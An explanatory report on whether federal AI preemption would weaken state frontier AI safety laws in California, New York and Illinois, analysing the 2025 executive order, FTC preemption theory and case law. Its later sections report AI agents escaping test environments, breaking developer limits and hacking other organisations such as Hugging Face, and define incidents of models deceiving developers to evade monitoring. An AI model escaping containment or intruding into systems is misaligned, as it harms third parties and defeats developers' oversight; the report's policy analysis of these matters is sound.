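# Would an overriding federal AI policy weaken state AI safety laws?

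## What is the argument that federal policy would weaken state AI safety rules?

Several US states, including California and New York, have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power (usually more than 10^26 operations). These laws require developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models, and to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). Congress has enacted no comparable statute. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace differing state rules and told federal agencies to act against the most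 onerous state AI laws until that standard exists.

Critics argue that an overriding federal policy would leave people less protected from dangerous AI because agencies would cancel state duties or deter states from imposing them, and nothing as strong would replace them. Supporters reply that one capable federal regime would protect people better than several weak state ones. The two sides often mean different things by "federal policy" and "weakening", and defining those terms resolves some of the disagreement.

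The main events span about a year and a half. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a filing by a privacy advocacy group, gives the date of the California law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the other dates.

- July 1, 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
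- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the state's frontier safety law.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order.
- March 20, 2026: the White House publishes a framework for the national AI law it wants from Congress.
- July 23, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan releases an outline under which stricter state laws would survive that bill.

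### Which federal documents can displace state law

Congress can displace state law by passing a statute, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption.

An agency regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under power from Congress. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a regulation can also preempt state laws, but only if Congress has authorized the agency, expressly or by implication, both to regulate the subject and to override inconsistent state laws. An agency that wants to preempt state AI laws must therefore first find an existing statute that lets it regulate AI.

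A policy statement explains how an agency reads a law it already enforces. Unlike a formal rule, it binds nobody outside the agency. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*, from an association of privacy professionals, compares these two options for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. A formal trade rule takes the FTC about seven years. A federal appeals court once upheld such a rule against the objection that it overrode state law, because the FTC had written it to preempt state law only where the two directly conflicted. A policy statement is much faster to issue, but it cannot preempt state law any further than the underlying statute does.

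An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell an agency to start writing a rule, but it cannot repeal or suspend a state law. Bullock points out that the December 2025 order does not claim to do so. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), which is hostile to the order, makes the same point, and so do people who want state AI laws gone. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes Congress as the only branch with the authority for broad preemption.

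Congress has so far declined to use that authority. Lawmakers had refused twice in one year by the time Trump signed the order, first in the 99-to-1 vote and then by leaving preemption out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted in late November that the attempts since then were an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". These documents cannot override state safety laws by their own force, so critics who warn that federal policy will do so must be warning about how officials use the documents, or about a future statute.

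### Express and implied preemption

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), written for Congress, explains the two forms of preemption. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly states that it displaces state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers this from the structure and purpose of federal law.

Courts can infer preemption on a few grounds. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states (field preemption), as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. State and federal law may also conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. But courts also presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues add that the Supreme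 Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, so nobody should count on it. They also warn that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a court may still find a state law outside the clause preempted based on its reading of the statute's purpose.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", in this case the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive business practices. The commission's theory is that a state that pushes companies to distort their models' answers is pushing them to deceive customers. No court has tested this theory, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, which adds that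 state laws on transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users. The theory is therefore poorly suited to challenging the frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not require a model to answer anything falsely.

### Floors and ceilings

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed but not fall below. For example, the Clean Water Act lets states set water quality standards stricter than the federal ones, and states have done so, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a legal nonprofit. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. The text of a floor and a ceiling can differ by a single provision. Duke University (2022) describes floor preemption as an express preemption clause combined with a savings clause, which lists the state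 laws that stay in force, in this case the stricter ones.

Suppose Congress required developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and one state already required a report within 3. If the federal deadline is a floor, states can be stricter, so the developer must still report to that state by day 3. If it is a ceiling, it overrides the state's rule and the developer has until day 15. The deadline would be 15 days under either design in a state with a 30-day rule or no rule, so the choice matters only where a state is stricter than Congress. This is why people who agree on the need for a federal law can still disagree sharply over this clause.

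If Congress set the 15-day deadline and wrote nothing about state law, the outcome would be less certain. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting on day 3, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the state rule is an obstacle to Congress's goals, for instance by claiming that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate before they report.

Congress could go further and bar the state rule without setting a deadline of its own, which would leave the developer with no legal duty to report. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 took this general approach, and EPIC objects that such bans create a regulatory vacuum.

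Numbers of days are easy to compare, but many safety duties are not. Someone would have to decide whether a state audit is "more protective" than a federal duty to report, and the answer is not obvious. This is a current problem for the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar new state obligations on developers in the areas it covers. Under Trahan's November outline, it would instead set a minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not endorsed the change.

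### The argument, premise by premise

With those terms in place, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. State laws impose safety duties that change what developers do.
2. Treating federal policy as overriding gives agencies the means and the reason to cancel those duties or to discourage states from adopting and enforcing them.
3. No equally strong federal duty takes their place.
4. So protection falls.

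The conclusion depends on all three premises, and each is disputed. Bullock, who opposes the order, describes California's SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires safety protocols of the sort every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If that is right, losing the law might change little. But a law that requires nothing new can't be much of a burden either, which weakens its opponents' case. Companies can also drop a voluntary practice whenever they like, which they can't do with a legal duty.

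The second premise combines two claims, that federal policy would cancel state laws and that it would discourage them. Only cancelling a law requires legal power. The critics' own legal analysis weakens the claim about cancellation, because if an order and a policy statement cannot preempt anything, agencies will struggle to strike down a state safety law without help from Congress. The claim about discouragement is stronger. Ko and Stroud (2026) make the fullest case for it in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, arguing that the administration has combined the prospect of lawsuits, conditions on federal grants and public signals of disapproval into a system that leaves state lawmaking "legally available, yet practically discouraged". A legislator who expects a federal challenge or the loss of broadband money may let a bill die without any court ruling.

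The order's effect probably depends on the state. Bullock thinks the threat to grants is the part most likely to affect state legislation, but cites two conservative commentators' observation that California and New York can afford to forgo the money, while small rural states need it. If they are right, the threat would do less to weaken the frontier safety laws already in force than to deter other states from passing their own.

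Trump's order gives the agencies a reason to act. It makes it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI through a minimally burdensome framework, and it judges state laws against that aim. The White House framework of March 2026 goes further in one respect, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers, the article reported. But requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports apply to the companies that develop models, so states would very likely be barred from imposing them.

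Whether a federal duty would replace the preempted state rules depends almost entirely on the kind of federal policy. The order contains no safety duty for developers. Trump did direct the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but Bullock knows of no statute that would let the agency impose one. A new statute could create a safety duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress has handled earlier technologies and found that it does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Both bills now in the House fit that pattern, since they would create federal safety duties. The question is then how strong those duties would be compared with the state rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a news report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should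 protect at least as much as it preempts".

### The rival argument

Supporters of a single standard can set out their case in the same form.

1. The gravest risks from frontier models cross state lines.
2. The federal government has expertise, above all in national security, that states lack.
3. Differing state rules cost companies effort without a matching gain in safety.
4. So one capable federal regime protects better than several weak state ones, even if some state duties disappear.

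Opponents of preemption still see a role for the federal government in AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wrote a state AI safety bill and opposes broad preemption, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The National Governors Association would also leave risks of national and international scope to the federal government, but asks that states keep their authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

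The premise about cost is more contested. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is costly and self-defeating, and concludes that a federal framework must preempt state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told the panel that Keith covered that the burden falls hardest on small businesses. His example was conflicting online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but frontier safety laws are a different body of law, and their heaviest duties usually apply only to companies with large revenues, so the concern about small businesses is weaker there.

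The rival argument depends on the word "capable". Its supporters are comparing the state laws with a federal regime that Congress has not created, whereas critics of the order are comparing them with what federal agencies are doing now. Both could be right, because executive pressure without a statute could reduce protection in 2026 and a well-designed statute could increase it later. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) takes roughly this position on the Great American AI Act draft, a House proposal of June 2026 that pairs federal safety duties with a three-year bar on state laws regulating model development. He rates it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but still judges it worse than nothing as written because it would preempt so much state law.

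### Three senses of "weaken"

State AI safety rules can weaken in their text, in their enforcement, or in their effect on how carefully companies behave. One can weaken without the others, and evidence that one has weakened is often poor evidence that another has.

In the plainest sense, weakening state AI safety rules means leaving fewer legal duties in force, because a court strikes down a law, a legislature repeals or trims it, or Congress preempts it. Weakening also includes the loss of duties that a state would have enacted but did not, though these are much harder to count. Ko and Stroud caution that the total number of state AI laws can keep rising while those that bind frontier developers stall, so the total is a poor guide.

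Federal policy can weaken a state AI law without changing its text, by reducing enforcement. Trump's order directs agencies to consider whether they may limit certain grants to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce disfavored AI laws while they receive the money. Developers in those states would have the same duties on paper, but nobody would penalize a breach during that period. In Colorado, Jung recounts, the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI Act in April 2026, on the day the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it. The legislature replaced the law only afterward. Federal pressure was not the only factor, since Colorado's governor had long criticized the act.

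The third sense, less careful conduct by developers, matters most for safety. Developers might test less, report more slowly, or release a model they would otherwise have held back. If Bullock is right that SB 53 mostly requires what companies already do, repealing it would remove legal duties but might change conduct very little, at least at first. Conduct can also become less careful while the law's text and the state's willingness to enforce it stay the same. EPIC raises this concern about the FTC's proposed statement, which it says threatens companies with federal action for complying with state AI laws. A company that believed the threat might do less than state law requires, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, because much of what they know about a developer's safety practices comes from the developer's own reports.

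## What do state safety laws require, and do they change what developers do?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. The duties in California's SB 53 began on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment replacing its text on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

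Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Capitol News Illinois). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Any evidence of how state safety laws work in practice therefore comes from one state over about eleven months.

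### What the three laws require

The table compares the duties in three state laws, based on their text: *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A "large" developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

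| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same threshold |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish it and follow it | Publish it "in detail" and follow it | Publish it and follow it, from 2028 |
| Model report | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release, with machine-readable risk summaries |
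| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
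| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Broad, held by an office in the Department of Financial Services | No explicit general power |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The safety duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which all three statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far above the harm from an ordinary data breach. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer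 or user.

A safety framework must cover ten topics. They include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers are also legally required to follow their own frameworks. A developer may change its framework, even to lower its standards, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back.

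The model report is a shorter document about one model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that already publishes a system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model, can put the information there.

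Some of what the states collect is not made public. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries give officials some information about models that companies have not released. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

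The duty to report critical safety incidents covers only four kinds of event. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that lost control of a model might therefore not have to report it to the state, even if the model then broke into another company's servers.

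California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Bullock considers this protection crucial because legal AI development could still create serious risks to national security. In California, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports they receive with their directors every quarter. New York's act has no equivalent.

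The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and far less for the leading developers. Fines could add up because they apply to each violation, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the state laws do not clearly limit how much a continuing breach can cost per day. Frontier developers below the $500 million line must still report incidents and publish model reports, but none of the three civil penalty provisions covers them.

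All three laws also let federal incident reporting rules substitute for their own without preemption. New York and California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, and Illinois must designate any that qualify. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal rule satisfies the state duty, but breaking that rule counts as breaking the state law. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable independent audits, and New York asks for copies of the reports. These provisions weaken the complaint about duplicate reporting, at least for frontier safety, because the states have already agreed to accept comparable federal reports in place of their own.

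### How little a developer can publish and still comply

The statutes list the topics a framework must cover but set few standards for how well a developer must address them. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, which only have to explain whether and how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

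A developer can comply with California's SB 53 while disclosing little about its practices. By Bullock's account, Elon Musk's company xAI does so by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms, although Musk often warns that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. Competitors' frameworks typically contain much more, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to use SB 53 to make xAI match them. He approves of the law's light touch overall and presents thin disclosure as its downside.

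A framework with few specifics also weakens the duty to follow it. If a company promises to run a named test before each release and to delay the release if the model fails, an attorney general can check whether it did so, but a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is nearly impossible to break. The companies with the most detailed frameworks therefore carry the most legal risk under SB 53, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to include less detail.

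New York's RAISE Act could reduce this problem in two ways. It requires large developers to describe their practices in detail, and it lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office can charge large developers for its running costs, so it doesn't have to compete with other programs for money. Bullock doubts this will be enough, because he expects practical and constitutional limits to prevent a state financial regulator from overseeing California software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could. His view is a prediction, since the office's powers have not yet taken effect.

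Illinois relies on auditors instead. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

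Bullock thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed but expects them to work poorly, because developers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to cause as little trouble as possible, and competition between them could keep lowering audit standards. The statute bars auditors and developers from having a financial stake in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings, but auditors would still want to be rehired. A regulator could license auditors and revoke the licenses of lenient ones, but SB 315 creates no licensing system and gives Illinois no explicit rulemaking power to create one.

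A second difficulty is that even a strict auditor would have little basis for declaring a breach if a company had faithfully followed a vague framework. The audit tests compliance with the statute, which largely requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. The audit report might still embarrass the company by exposing weak internal controls.

State safety laws are light largely because of choices lawmakers made before the president signed the December 2025 order. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the history. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a heavier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 53's sponsors added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also originally required audits, but the requirement met fierce opposition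 and is not in the final law. That law also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). CSIS concludes that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Because state safety laws can lose strength without federal action, it is harder to blame later weakening on the federal government.

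### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

The clearest sign that SB 53 had changed conduct would be a company taking a new safety measure that it would not have taken without the law. Publishing a framework is weak evidence of that, because the major developers already did so voluntarily. But the California legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information. The law is most likely to matter for the developers that did not, and for any leading company that later wants to stop publishing. Even though xAI's framework is thin, the company must now keep it public, review it every year and follow it.

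Incident reports would be better evidence, because companies had no comparable duty to the state before. However, SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due that year. New York's first incident summary follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until those summaries appear, the public will have no official count to show whether the reporting system is working well or is barely used.

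Public disclosures in 2026 give some reason for doubt. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a series of cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of limits set by developers. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may still have complied with SB 53, because a company can report to the state in confidence long before it tells the public, and many of the cases may have fallen outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. But if they did fall outside it, the law did not require companies to report the kind of failure that most alarmed people that year.

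On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean toward transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. The framework goes further than SB 53's reporting duty in one respect, because it also covers incidents that don't involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. But it came after a widely reported attack by the company's agents, so public embarrassment and the prospect of liability are at least as plausible an explanation for it as the statute. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI could withdraw it.

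### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important state action against a frontier developer so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, is based on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, while his office continued to monitor the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

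The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both are general laws that could also be used against a car maker or a chemical plant. SB 53 is not a separate cause of action, but it could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices allows claims based on breaches of other statutes.

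Under the first ground, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. Under the second, he argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). He also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. This closely resembles a breach of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but a company's internal policies may not be the same document as its published framework.

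SB 53's limits may help explain why Bonta sued under older laws instead. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. SB 53 provides a civil penalty for breaches of its safety duties and mentions neither remedy. Under the older laws, Bonta also would not have to prove that an incident involved a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those laws would not necessarily bring larger penalties. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court that counted misled customers instead could reach a much larger sum.

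OpenAI denies that it has been careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. His point about other labs has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both acknowledged that their systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

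During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. This is the company's own count of losses of control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI has otherwise answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If he is right, even a state with a frontier safety law and a large legal staff has had trouble learning what happened inside a developer based there. A broader duty to report incidents would have required OpenAI to disclose them without a subpoena.

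Suits like this one could probably still be brought under a federal override, because the main federal proposals would leave generally applicable laws in place. Bonta could probably have brought the same case if SB 53 had never existed. But such suits are a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because they usually start after something has gone wrong, take years, and depend on an attorney general with the money and the will to pursue them. A framework published under SB 53 also contains specific statements about safety that a prosecutor can compare with what the company did, so deception claims would be harder to prove if companies no longer had to publish one.

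### How much there is to weaken

On paper, an override would remove legal protections and penalties as well as requirements to publish documents that companies already produce. No voluntary policy gives employees a legal right to report a danger or lets an attorney general fine a company for abandoning its own framework. The confidential summaries of internal risks also matter because the incidents that led to the OpenAI suit occurred during testing, before any release that would have required a model report.

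If Congress barred these laws in 2027, a count of what developers stopped doing would miss most of what the states had lost, because much of the loss would lie in the future. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect and its rulemaking office opens in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. No auditor would have filed a report under SB 315 before the ban, so there would be no decline in audit quality to observe.

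The overlap between the California, New York and Illinois laws gives them some protection against pressure on a single state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of frontier models operate nationwide. If California repealed SB 53 next year, large developers would still have to publish a framework for New York and report incidents to it within 72 hours. Audits are the exception, because only Illinois requires them. A federal statute that preempted all three laws would leave no such backup, so it is a much greater threat than a lawsuit against one state or a condition on its grants.

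There is far less evidence that the laws have changed what developers do. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and xAI's framework suggests that a reluctant company can meet the publication requirement with little effort. Repeal would probably matter most for a developer that had begun to find its commitments inconvenient, because it could then abandon them without publishing a justification or risking a fine.

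## Can federal agencies cancel a state AI law without Congress?

Federal agencies can override a state AI law only where an existing statute gives them that power. No agency had overridden a frontier safety law by early December 2026. The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law. Trump's December 2025 order called for both approaches. Agencies finished some of that work late and appear not to have finished other parts. The fullest preemption argument any agency has published is in the FTC's proposed policy statement, which mostly concerns discrimination law.

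### What Trump ordered and what agencies delivered

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains five assignments that directly concern state laws. Another assignment, on conditions for broadband money and other grants, pressures states without acting on the laws themselves.

| Assignment | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 | None until a court rules |
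| Commerce Department: publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; apparently still unpublished | None |
| FTC: issue a policy statement on AI and deception | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; not final | Binds nobody outside the agency |
| FCC: open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce names the laws | Apparently not yet due | A final rule could preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress |
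| White House advisers: recommend a preemptive statute | None | Published March 20 | None unless Congress enacts it |

The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for any other reason the attorney general accepts. The Justice Department had filed no suits when the law firm Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Even after a suit is filed, a state can keep enforcing its law until a judge orders it to stop. The judge would need to find a legal defect in the law, and conflict with the president's policy isn't one.

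The Commerce Department's evaluation had to cover, at a minimum, state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second kind matters more for frontier safety, because California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois are mostly disclosure and reporting laws.

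Commerce had still not published the evaluation as of April 24, six weeks after the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the federal campaign does not mention an evaluation either, so Commerce appears never to have named a frontier safety law as onerous. The only state law Trump singled out in the order was Colorado's AI Act.

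The missing evaluation also holds up the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Trump told its chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman's 90 days to do so start only when Commerce publishes its list. He could act sooner, but Broadband Breakfast lists no FCC proceeding among the year's main federal preemption attempts. This assignment comes closest to the subject of the frontier safety laws. If the FCC adopted a weak disclosure standard and a court upheld it, the standard could displace much of what SB 53 requires developers to publish and report.

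The legislative recommendation was a four-page document that Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Trump barred his advisers from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms). He left room for further exceptions but made none for catastrophic risk. The exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

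### What the Supreme Court requires of an agency

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court stated the basic rule that an agency has no power to act, let alone preempt a state's law, until Congress gives it that power. The FCC had ordered state regulators to use its method for calculating how fast telephone equipment loses value, even when they set prices for local service. The Court ruled against the FCC because Congress had reserved local service to the states. The FCC had argued that its method served national policy better, but the Court answered that an agency cannot enlarge its own authority for that reason.

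An FCC standard for AI models would face the same difficulty. The agency would have to show that Congress gave it authority over companies that train AI models, although its statutes mostly concern telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite services. It could once have relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

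An agency that does have authority can preempt a good deal of state law, even without saying so in its rule. Alexis Geier was injured while driving a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued, arguing that the car should have had one. The Transportation Department's rule for that period let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic protection and phase them in. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Court held 5 to 4 that federal law preempted her suit, because a state duty to install airbags would have obstructed the department's deliberate plan for a mix of devices. The statute had a savings clause for such lawsuits, but the Court held that the clause did not rule out implied preemption.

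*Geier* is probably the best precedent for agency preemption. But in that case the Transportation Department had written a binding safety rule under a car safety statute, and no federal agency has a comparable rule for frontier AI. The case would matter more if Congress had an agency write one. If the agency chose a 15-day reporting deadline to allow time for investigation, a developer could cite *Geier* to argue that New York's 72-hour deadline defeats that purpose, even if neither Congress nor the agency had mentioned state law.

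The Court gave much less weight to an agency's opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an antinausea drug, and a Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had given inadequate warnings. Wyeth argued that federal approval of the drug's label preempted her claim. It relied partly on the introduction to a regulation, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written that such lawsuits interfered with its work.

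The Court ruled for Levine. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's approval, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The justices also declined to defer to the FDA's view on preemption. The agency had first said that its regulation would not preempt state law, then said the opposite in the final version without giving states or other interested parties a chance to comment.

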